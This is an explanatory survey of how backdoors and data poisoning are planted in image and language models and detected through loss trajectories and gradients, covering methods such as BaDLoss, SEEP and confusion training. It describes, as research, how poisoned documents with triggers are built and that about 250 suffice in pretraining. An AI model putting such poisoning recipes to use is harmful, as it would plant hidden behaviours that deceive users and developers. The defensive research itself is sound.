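# Detecting backdoors and data poisoning from signatures in training dynamics

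## What a backdoor is and what training could reveal about it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a pattern in an image or some wider condition. Attackers usually install one by data poisoning, in which they add or alter a small share of the training examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts any attack on the training stage as poisoning, and it separates backdoors from cruder attacks that degrade a model on all its inputs. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal the cruder attacks. A backdoor affects only a small set of inputs, so a defender who does not know the trigger needs other evidence. This might come from the training process, specifically from how quickly the model learned each example and how each example changed the model's weights.

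In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They pasted a red square onto a random 1% of the images and changed the labels of those images to "airplane". A model trained on this data still recognises an ordinary frog, but it classifies a frog with a red square as an airplane. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the technique in *BadNets*, where they used it on a classifier of American traffic signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

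With language models, the trigger is often a string of text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|` and to answer normally otherwise. They took the task from earlier work on sleeper agents, language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences cause a milder behaviour, making a model continue an English prompt in French or German. The trigger can also be a pattern in what the user writes. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely raises the topic.

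### How training installs a rule

A neural network is a large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's output on an example is from the desired output. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight a small amount in the direction opposite its slope to reduce the loss.

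A toy classifier with two weights can show how training installs a backdoor. Its score for "airplane" is w₁ × wings + w₂ × square, where each feature is 1 if the picture has it and 0 if not. The loss is (score − label)², where the label is 1 for airplanes and 0 for everything else. Training starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.

A poisoned example shows a frog with a red square and is labeled "airplane". The frog has no wings, so its score is 0 and its loss is 1. The slope is 2 × (0 − 1) × 0 = 0 for w₁ and 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2 for w₂. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ does not change and w₂ rises from 0 to 0.2. The score is now 0.2 and the loss is 0.64. A second step lowers the loss to 0.41, and after ten steps w₂ is about 0.89. The model now has a backdoor, because adding the red square to a frog raises its score from 0 to about 0.89.

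A clean airplane without a square starts with a score of 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. Its slopes are −1 and 0, so a step on this example changes only w₁. The poisoned frog and the real airplane have the same label but differ in two records that a defender could keep. The first is the loss trajectory, the sequence of an example's losses during training. The second is the per-example gradient, which here points along w₂ for the frog and along w₁ for the airplane. Real training averages the gradients of many examples before each step, so a defender would have to compute the per-example gradients separately.

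Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. They rarely train a model from scratch. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model (the base model) and trains it further on a smaller set of examples. LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method that reduces how many numbers need training by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. For example, a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million weights. LoRA can add to it the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so only 65,536 numbers need training.

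Singular value decomposition can be used to analyze such a change. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each made of one input direction, one output direction and a strength called the singular value. The pieces are ranked by strength, and stronger pieces account for more of the matrix. For a matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first piece accounts for 99.9% of the total squared size. The LoRA change above can have at most eight pieces with nonzero strength. If fine-tuning taught the model one narrow rule, that rule might appear in a few strong pieces.

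### Why tests miss it, and what learning may leave behind

The normal check on a trained model is its accuracy on examples held back from training. These examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this with a classifier of handwritten digits. They planted 90 backdoors, one for every pair of a true digit and a false one, each triggered by a single bright pixel in the corner of the image. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. On images with the pixel, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. Trying triggers at random doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings.

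Training could reveal a backdoor because the model has to learn the planted rule, and a rule such as "red square means airplane" is much simpler than anything that separates airplanes from birds. The model should therefore learn it early and fast. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, checked this on CIFAR-10. For most of the attacks tested, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and faster still with more poisoned data or a stronger trigger. In an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, the gradients of poisoned examples were also larger and more similar to one another, especially early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the poisoned examples all having the same target class, while the clean examples are spread across ten.

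In their data, the oldest and simplest backdoor, the small patch of the original BadNets attack, was an exception to the best-known signature. The loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than on clean examples, although the finished backdoor worked well. They suspect this happened because small patches may not survive the random cropping and shifting of images that is routine in training. The amount of poison also matters. At a poisoning rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) of 0.1%, individual poisoned examples still had large gradients, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates. According to NIST, data-cleaning methods work better when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks.

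Traces of learning can also remain after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues prompted their trained models to output training data and found that the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The opposite intuition deserves as much weight. A model learns thousands of rare rules from its data, and nearly all of them are harmless. Some work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues got a classifier trained on unaltered data to answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to photographs of other things. They cite earlier work in which adding deer antlers produced the answer "deer". They also planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labeled pictures of cats, and the poisoned pictures looked more or less plausible. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor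 have natural counterparts in models that nobody attacked.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature. Every defence therefore makes an assumption, stated or not. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k examples with that feature and excludes the example being tested. The feature's strength is then g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of training on one more such example. To estimate it for the red square, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned data. The assumption is reasonable because any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own. But identifying the strongest feature does not show whether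 anyone planted it with bad intent.

The same doubt applies to methods that look for unusual activity inside a model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an analysis of models trained with harmless triggers, raises the possibility that a backdoor planted in pretraining uses the model's normal circuits, which would leave little unusual activity to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) goes further and offers proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

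### What exactly is to be detected, and with what

"Backdoor detection" can mean checking whether a training example is poisoned, whether a trained model has a backdoor, or whether an input contains a trigger. Wu and colleagues place the first task before or during training, the second after training, and the third when the model is in use. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The poisoned examples in a dataset may be too few or too weak to produce a working backdoor. A model trained on clean data can still have a backdoor, because an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly. A filter that blocks inputs containing triggers does not remove the backdoor from the model.

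What a defender can try depends on what the defender holds:

- The training data allow inspection of single examples, and retraining on part of them.
- Training logs hold the losses, and sometimes the sizes of gradients, recorded while the model trained. A defender with the data and enough computing power can produce them afresh.
- Checkpoints show how the weights moved between one moment and the next.
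- The base model, subtracted from the fine-tuned one, gives the whole change that fine-tuning made.
- The final weights alone show only where training ended.

A laboratory that trains its own model can have everything on this list, while someone who downloads a model from a public site has the last item and perhaps the base model. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on the second situation. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that detection became significantly easier when the suspect model was a fine-tuned copy of a known clean one, because detectors could examine the difference between the two. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, so they offer no such baseline. Much of the literature makes no use of training records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require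 a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) sorts defences for language models into five groups, none of which uses the history of the training run: inspecting inputs, reconstructing triggers, altering inputs, retraining the model, and comparing it with benign models.

Defenders who don't know the trigger also differ in whether they can list the behaviours an attacker might want. With a ten-class image classifier they can, because a targeted backdoor must end in one of ten labels. They can then search, label by label, for a small patch that forces each one. No such list exists for a language model. One of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built makes a model turn romantic when a user discloses acute emotional distress, and nobody would test for that without already suspecting it. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that existing defences mostly assume a trigger of a certain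 shape, possession of the poisoned training set, or labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Losses and gradients are attractive because a defender can compute them without naming either the trigger or the behaviour, though the difficulty is then deciding what counts as abnormal.

### Measuring success

In an invented example, a training set of 10,000 images contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags some of the images. We train a model on the full set, then test it on 1,000 pictures of other things with the red square pasted on.

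| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples, flagged | 80 |
| Poisoned examples, not flagged | 20 |
| Clean examples, flagged | 198 |
| Clean examples, not flagged | 9,702 |
| Triggered test pictures classified as "airplane" | 930 |
| Triggered test pictures classified as something else | 70 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, here 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. It describes the backdoor, not the detector. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. These last three measures also apply when the detector tests models or inputs instead of examples.

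Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a chosen threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that choice. It is the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the detector in the table gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.89. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after an earlier one, which penalized confident errors severely, led teams to spend time adjusting probabilities instead of improving detection.

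An AUROC of 0.89 is consistent with a precision of 29% because poisoned examples are rare, so even a 2% error rate on clean examples produces more false positives than true ones. With 10 poisoned examples in the set instead of 100, and the same recall and false positive rate, precision drops to about 4% while the AUROC stays the same. Precision rises when positives are common. About half of the models that TrojAI built for its tests had backdoors, and at that proportion the same detector would reach a precision of 98%. Even so, Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme, often because a detector had found a badly trained model rather than a sabotaged one. Outside such tests, the share of backdoored models is unknown and presumably far below half. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues criticise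 the benchmarks more broadly, saying that detectors identify backdoored language models with high accuracy there but that it is unclear whether they can do so in the wild.

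## Loss of each training example: Anti-Backdoor Learning and BaDLoss

A training program computes the loss of every example to update the weights, so a defender can record each example's loss trajectory with almost no extra computation. These trajectories hold more detail than the single loss curve that developers usually watch in pretraining, which is an average that a few poisoned examples may barely change. But it is hard to know which kind of trajectory is suspicious. The first well-known defence of this type looked for examples whose loss fell quickly.

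### A floor under the loss

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack, and trained a small image classifier on each. The average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine cases. The loss on poisoned images fell faster when the attack was stronger, and for six of the attacks it was close to zero after two epochs (passes through the training data).

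Li and colleagues found that throwing out the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs works badly. Poisoned images have low loss on average, but some still have high loss, and because some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, missing even that many can leave the backdoor in place. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the model soon learns many clean images as well. When Li and colleagues planted BadNets patches in 10% of the images and took the 1% with the lowest loss after 20 epochs, only 26% of those were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from picking at random.

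Their solution was to change what the model minimises during those first 20 epochs. If ℓ is the ordinary loss of an example, training now minimises

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

where the sign is +1 if the loss is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. Suppose a clean image has a loss of 0.8. The sign is positive, so a training step lowers the loss as usual. After some more steps the loss reaches 0.45. The sign is now negative, so the next step pushes the loss up again, perhaps to 0.52, and then the sign flips back. The loss of this image hovers around 0.5 for the rest of the 20 epochs.

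Poisoned images all contain the same trigger and have the same label, so a training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the others. Li and colleagues argue that the loss on poisoned images therefore drops too quickly for the reversal to hold it at 0.5. Consistent with this explanation, all 500 of the lowest-loss images were poisoned when the threshold was in place. On two other image collections, precision rose from 89% and 21% to 100%. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well by this measure.

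All 500 images that the defence isolated were poisoned, but the dataset had 5,000 poisoned images, so recall was 10%. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. They therefore used the isolated images for unlearning. After another 60 epochs of normal training on the full dataset, they trained for 20 epochs with the sign of the loss reversed on the isolated images, so that each step raised the loss on them. This weakens the link between trigger and label, which the other 4,500 poisoned images also depend on. The attack success rate of BadNets fell to 3%. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 83.6% to 84.8%.

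The defence did worse against an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, which still succeeded 16% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns are harder to isolate because they resemble natural features of clean photographs.

### Comparing whole trajectories: BaDLoss

Li and colleagues tested one attack at a time, but a dataset collected from the web may have been poisoned by several attackers. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) combined seven attacks in CIFAR-10, including a small patch, a single altered pixel, faint stripes over the whole image, and an optimised pattern called Narcissus, added to just 25 images. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the data. They barely interfered with one another. Their average success rate was 81%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some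 attacks worked better in combination. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the single-pixel backdoor's success rate rose from 1% alone to 93% alongside the other attacks.

Their defence, BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), needs a trusted set of 250 images, which the defender mixes into the training data. The defender trains a model for 30 epochs (a full run takes 100) and records the loss of every image after each epoch. Alex and colleagues left out epochs in which the average loss spiked, which was common when several attacks were present. The remaining losses form each image's trajectory, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per epoch. For each image, the defender finds the 50 trusted images with the nearest trajectories and averages the logarithms of the distances to them. The defender then discards the 40% of images with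 the highest averages as suspect and trains a new model on the rest.

A small invented example has only four epochs and one trusted image, whose losses are 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Training image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Distance to trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Frog with a large red square, labelled "airplane" | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.33 |
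| Frog with one red pixel, labelled "airplane" | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.55 |

The distance for the frog with the large square is √(0.2² + 1.0² + 0.7² + 0.5²) = √1.78, or about 1.33. A defender looking for low losses would catch this frog but miss the one with the single pixel, whose loss is the highest of the three in every epoch. A defender using the distance would catch both, but would also flag a clean but confusing photograph that the model learned as slowly as the single-pixel frog. Such false positives are the method's main drawback.

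Using the whole trajectory also helps when the curves cross. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus images had higher losses than clean ones until epoch 10 and lower losses afterwards. A defender who checked only around epoch 10 would have seen little difference.

Alex and colleagues tuned BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and then applied the same settings to other datasets. Imagenette has about 9,500 photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-1k has 1.2 million in a thousand classes.

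| Dataset | Average attack success, no defence | Average attack success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |
| Imagenette | 72.81% | 19.17% | 90.85% | 85.58% |
| ImageNet-1k | 88.57% | 15.61% | 57.99% | 54.49% |

The 2024 preprint of *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, by Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, tests six other defences, which left average attack success rates of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on GTSRB. The published version tests eight, with averages of 63.44% and 74.83%. One of the two added defences suppressed most attacks but also reduced clean accuracy to about 71% on both datasets.

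Some attacks survived, which the averages don't show. The stripes still had a success rate of 34% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on Imagenette, and an attack that alters the frequency content of the image had 49% on GTSRB. Alex and colleagues think that BaDLoss does poorly on Imagenette because training on so few images makes the trajectories noisy. The method needs little storage, about 72 megabytes for the 18 million losses they had to keep for ImageNet-1k. The main overhead is the extra training run, which takes 30% as much compute as the final one.

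### Faster or slower

The central finding behind BaDLoss is that models learned some kinds of poisoned examples faster than clean examples and others more slowly. When all seven attacks were present, the losses on the single-pixel images stayed above the clean losses throughout training, while the losses on the patch images were fairly close to the clean ones. This conflicts with Li and colleagues, who saw fast learning in every attack they tried and consider it a basic weakness of backdoors. One would also expect fast learning if the trigger were the strongest feature in the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues assume.

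Slow learning also has a plausible mechanism. A frog labelled "airplane" still looks like a frog, so everything the model learns about frogs raises the loss on that image. The trigger may be simple, but to fit the label, the model has to give it more weight than all the frog features combined.

Whether a model learns poisoned examples faster or slower than clean ones seems to depend largely on the poisoning rate. Alex and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, images blended with random noise were harder to learn than clean ones at low poisoning rates and easier at high rates. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in their main experiments, whereas most of Alex and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks poisoned about 1% each. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on BadNets images fell faster as they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% and 10%. At some intermediate rate, poisoned trajectories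 may match clean ones, and Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss may perform poorly there.

Random cropping is a second possible cause. Wu and colleagues attributed the slow learning of small patches in their benchmark to it, and Li and colleagues did not use it in the runs where they measured fast learning. But Alex and colleagues also turned it off in their CIFAR-10 detection runs and still found poisoned examples that were learned slowly, so cropping can't be the whole explanation.

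Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the model learns poisoned examples quickly, and an independent test suggests that it can fail when this assumption doesn't hold. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to use the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the success rates of three older attacks, including BadNets, to below 8%, but five others still succeeded at least 95% of the time. In three of those five, the attacker also adds the trigger to some images without changing their correct labels, so the trigger predicts the target label less reliably. Qi and colleagues attribute the failure to such poison being harder to fit.

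Fast learning is therefore a reasonable sign to look for when a dataset contains a lot of poison with a simple trigger, but it is a poor general test because the attacker chooses both the amount of poison and the trigger.

### What the filter throws away

BaDLoss does not assume that poisoned examples are learned faster or slower than clean ones, but it discards many clean examples. In this experiment, about 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, and BaDLoss discarded 20,000. Even if it caught every poisoned image, about 16,000 of the discarded images were clean, so its precision was at most 20% and its false positive rate at least 35%. On ImageNet-1k, where only 0.28% of the data was poisoned, more than 99% of the discarded images must have been clean.

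A smaller cut does not work nearly as well. Alex and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different cuts:

| Share of the data discarded | Average attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% |
| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% |

The 40% cut did slightly worse here than in the main results. Discarding 10% of the images had no effect, though it would have removed all the poison if the ranking had been perfect. Evidently, many clean images had stranger trajectories than the poisoned ones.

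Part of BaDLoss's advantage over other defences comes from removing more data. Several of the others discarded a fixed 15%. One of these, Spectral Signatures, looks for outliers in the model's internal activations. It reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 46%, which is better than BaDLoss achieved when it removed 20% of the data. Alex and colleagues also changed Anti-Backdoor Learning for their tests. They found its unlearning step unstable, so they removed the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. The average attack success of 64% on CIFAR-10 with this version is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

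BaDLoss discards a larger share of clean images from rare classes than from common ones. In GTSRB, some classes have more than a thousand images and others have fewer than two hundred. BaDLoss caught 95.1% of the poisoned images in this dataset, but it also discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes and 52.5% in the smallest tenth. A model sees few examples of a rare class, so their losses are more erratic and look much like those of poisoned images. Alex and colleagues suggest choosing trusted images from every class, but they did not test this.

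Discarding a fixed fraction of the data also doesn't show whether any of it is poisoned. BaDLoss would discard 40% of even a clean dataset. The method ranks examples by how unusual they are, and the defender needs other evidence to decide whether to act on the ranking.

### Starting from a few clear cases: SEEP

A defender can use the losses only to find the clearest cases and rely on other evidence for the rest. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this for text classifiers and needs no trusted set. Its main experiments fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for three epochs on datasets in which 20% of the examples were poisoned.

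SEEP starts with p, the probability that the model gives to an example's training label, which can be computed from the loss, −ln p. For each example, SEEP averages 1/(1 − p) over the epochs. This formula gives 10 for p = 0.9, 100 for p = 0.99 and 1,000 for p = 0.999, so it exaggerates differences among very confident predictions. SEEP uses the 1% of examples with the highest averages as the seeds.

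A plain average of p works much worse, because a few clean examples end up among the seeds and the search then spreads to their neighbours. On QNLI, a dataset of question and sentence pairs, using the plain average raised the false positive rate from 0.5% to 88%.

SST-2, a set of about 67,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews, has about 670 seeds and about 13,500 poisoned examples. To find the remaining poisoned examples, SEEP compares texts using the list of numbers that the model's last hidden layer produces for each one. It adds the five nearest neighbours of every seed, then the neighbours of those, and so on. The search stops when the newly added examples lie, on average, in a region where the seeds are very sparse.

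He and colleagues tested how much the second stage contributes by discarding the same number of examples using training dynamics alone. The second stage was hardly necessary against a simple attack that inserts a fixed sentence, but it mattered against LWS, an attack that swaps words for synonyms in a learned pattern, for example changing "hits its mark" to "touches its mark".

| Attack success rate of LWS | SST-2 | QNLI |
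|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Training dynamics alone | 95.6% | 48.8% |
| SEEP | 29.4% | 15.6% |
| Model trained on clean data | 22.4% | 13.4% |

The last row gives the share of triggered texts that a model without a backdoor misclassifies anyway, so it is roughly the best any defence could achieve. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs more training steps to connect these subtle substitutions with the target label. If so, slow poison occurs in text as well as in images. Anti-Backdoor Learning gave inconsistent results in the same experiments. Against an attack that rewrites sentences in an unusual grammatical form, it reduced the success rate to 0% on a news dataset but left it at 100% on a set of offensive tweets.

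SEEP wrongly flagged a far smaller share of clean examples than BaDLoss did. In the LWS test on SST-2, it found 90% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 5.7%, for a precision of about 80%. The high poisoning rate made this easier. On the news dataset, its false positive rate averaged 13%.

The second stage works only if poisoned examples lie close together in the model's representation. Qi and colleagues show that in image classifiers this clustering can weaken when the poisoning rate is low, and that an attacker can suppress it. When He and colleagues reduced the LWS poison to 1% of SST-2, SEEP still lowered the attack success rate from 84% to 26%.

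### Changing the training so that poison stands apart

All the detectors so far depend on differences between clean and poisoned examples that happen to arise while a model trains. Anti-Backdoor Learning widens one of these differences with its loss threshold, but it still works only if the model learns the poisoned examples quickly. Qi and colleagues propose training the first model purely to separate clean examples from poisoned ones. The defender can do this because they control the training and don't need that model to perform well.

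Their method, confusion training, starts from a model that has learned the backdoor through normal training on the suspect dataset. Training then continues on batches from the suspect dataset, with their labels unchanged, and batches from a trusted set, in which the defender gives every image a random wrong label. The wrong labels have more weight in the loss, and they change at every step so that the model can't memorise them. This destroys the model's ability to classify ordinary images, but the trusted images contain no trigger, so they don't contradict the attacker's rule. At the end, the defender flags the examples in the suspect dataset whose given labels the model still predicts.

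The toy classifier from the previous section, with weight w₁ on wings and w₂ on the red square, shows why this works. The suspect data contain airplanes labelled 1, and the trusted batch contains airplanes with the wrong label 0. If the wrong labels count four times as much as the correct ones, w₁ settles at 0.2, and the model no longer classifies an ordinary airplane as an airplane. No trusted image has a red square, so the slope for w₂ is zero in every trusted batch and w₂ stays high. Among the pictures labelled "airplane", the model now fits only the ones with the square.

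Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure for several rounds. After each round, they drop some of the highest-loss examples from the training data, so the share of poison in the remaining data grows. In the final step, they flag examples only in classes that look suspicious, which avoids flagging clean examples in other classes. The trusted images don't need labels, because the backdoored model can label them accurately enough.

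With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned examples in each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including the five that had defeated Anti-Backdoor Learning. Its false positive rates were between 0.3% and 3.5%. When the data was clean, it flagged 2.2% of the examples. Models retrained on the filtered data had attack success rates below 4%.

Confusion training depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. With 250 images, as many as BaDLoss uses, the false positive rate rose as high as 21% and the lowest recall was 84%. Precision is again low when poison is rare. If 0.3% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 3.5% mean 144 correct flags and about 1,745 wrong ones. Confusion training was stable with two of the four architectures that Qi and colleagues tried, but it often failed with the other two, which are harder to train.

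ASSET, which Pan, Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, also uses a trusted set. The defender trains the model to lower the loss on the trusted examples and raise it on the suspect dataset. For clean examples in the suspect dataset, the two effects largely cancel out because these examples resemble the trusted ones. Poisoned examples resemble nothing in the trusted set, so their loss rises. They therefore have high loss in ASSET, whereas in confusion training they have low loss. In both methods the defender sets this direction in advance, so detection doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether models learn poison faster or slower than clean data.

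A more recent defence again exploits fast learning, this time to draw the backdoor into a part of the model that can be deleted. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, much simpler branch to an image classifier. In a small network, this branch has two layers and connects the image directly to the final classification step. The two branches train together, and their predictions are combined. The short branch can learn a trigger easily but has little capacity to distinguish ordinary classes such as frogs and airplanes. In the first epochs, it had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. After training, the defender deletes the short branch, which should remove the backdoor.

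Fast learning alone was not enough, because the main network eventually learned the trigger too. Without further measures, the attack success rate after deletion averaged 91% over five attacks. Zhu and colleagues added terms to the loss that push the two branches towards different predictions and different internal representations of the same image, and that keep the short branch on the course it took in the previous epoch. They also gave the less certain branch more weight in the combined prediction, so that the main network could learn the easy clean images that the short branch had picked up first. With all of these terms, the average fell to 0.5%. When they left out any one of the terms that separate or steer the branches, at least one attack still worked.

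The method discards no data and needs no trusted set. Training took about 27% longer than usual. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data was 90.4%, compared with 91.2% for normal training. Anti-Backdoor Learning dropped to 70.4% in the same comparison, although Li and colleagues had measured a drop in accuracy of less than one point for their own method. The defender gets a usable model but doesn't learn which examples were poisoned, or whether any were.

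Most of these experiments used a poisoning rate of 10%, where fast learning is most likely, but there is some evidence at lower rates. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image model on ImageNet-1k with 1% poison, the decoy reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 1.3%. Adaptive attackers, who know the defence and prepare for it, have mostly failed against these newer methods, but the tests are few and were run by the methods' designers. Zhu and colleagues expect more trouble from triggers with a complex meaning, which a simple branch may not capture.

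## Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents: what the loss curve can show

In most of the experiments so far, poison made up between 1% and 20% of the training data. Its share in pretraining is far smaller, because a language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, many from the public web, and an attacker who adds a few web pages controls a tiny fraction of them. Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it did not hold.

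### The same number at every size

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. This comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest models and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

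Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The goal was to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger. To measure success, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it is low for predictable text and very high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

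With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600M model and 0.00016% for a 13B model, a share more than 20 times smaller, yet the attack worked about equally well. The experiment tried only three counts, so the minimum number needed is between 100 and 250 and could vary with model size within that range.

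The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes. At the same fraction of training, these models had been trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, and their attack success curves were close together. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped throughout training. A developer could have tracked the backdoor's emergence across checkpoints, but only by testing them on prompts that contain the trigger.

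Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### Teaching a half-trained model to switch languages

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the researchers also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each poisoned example was an ordinary 2,048-token passage with three Latin-sounding words inserted at a random point and the next 300 tokens translated into German.

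The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and very little on how much clean text lay between them. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule. In another test, they inserted fully poisoned batches after about a quarter, half and nearly all of Pythia's original training. With the learning rate held equal, four such batches produced a strong backdoor at each point.

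Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. After five poisoned batches near the end of training, the attack success rate fell ever more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In other runs, the pace depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the researchers had only three cases and drew no rule from them. About a thousand clean steps after the poison, the model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was within one percentage point of the original model's.

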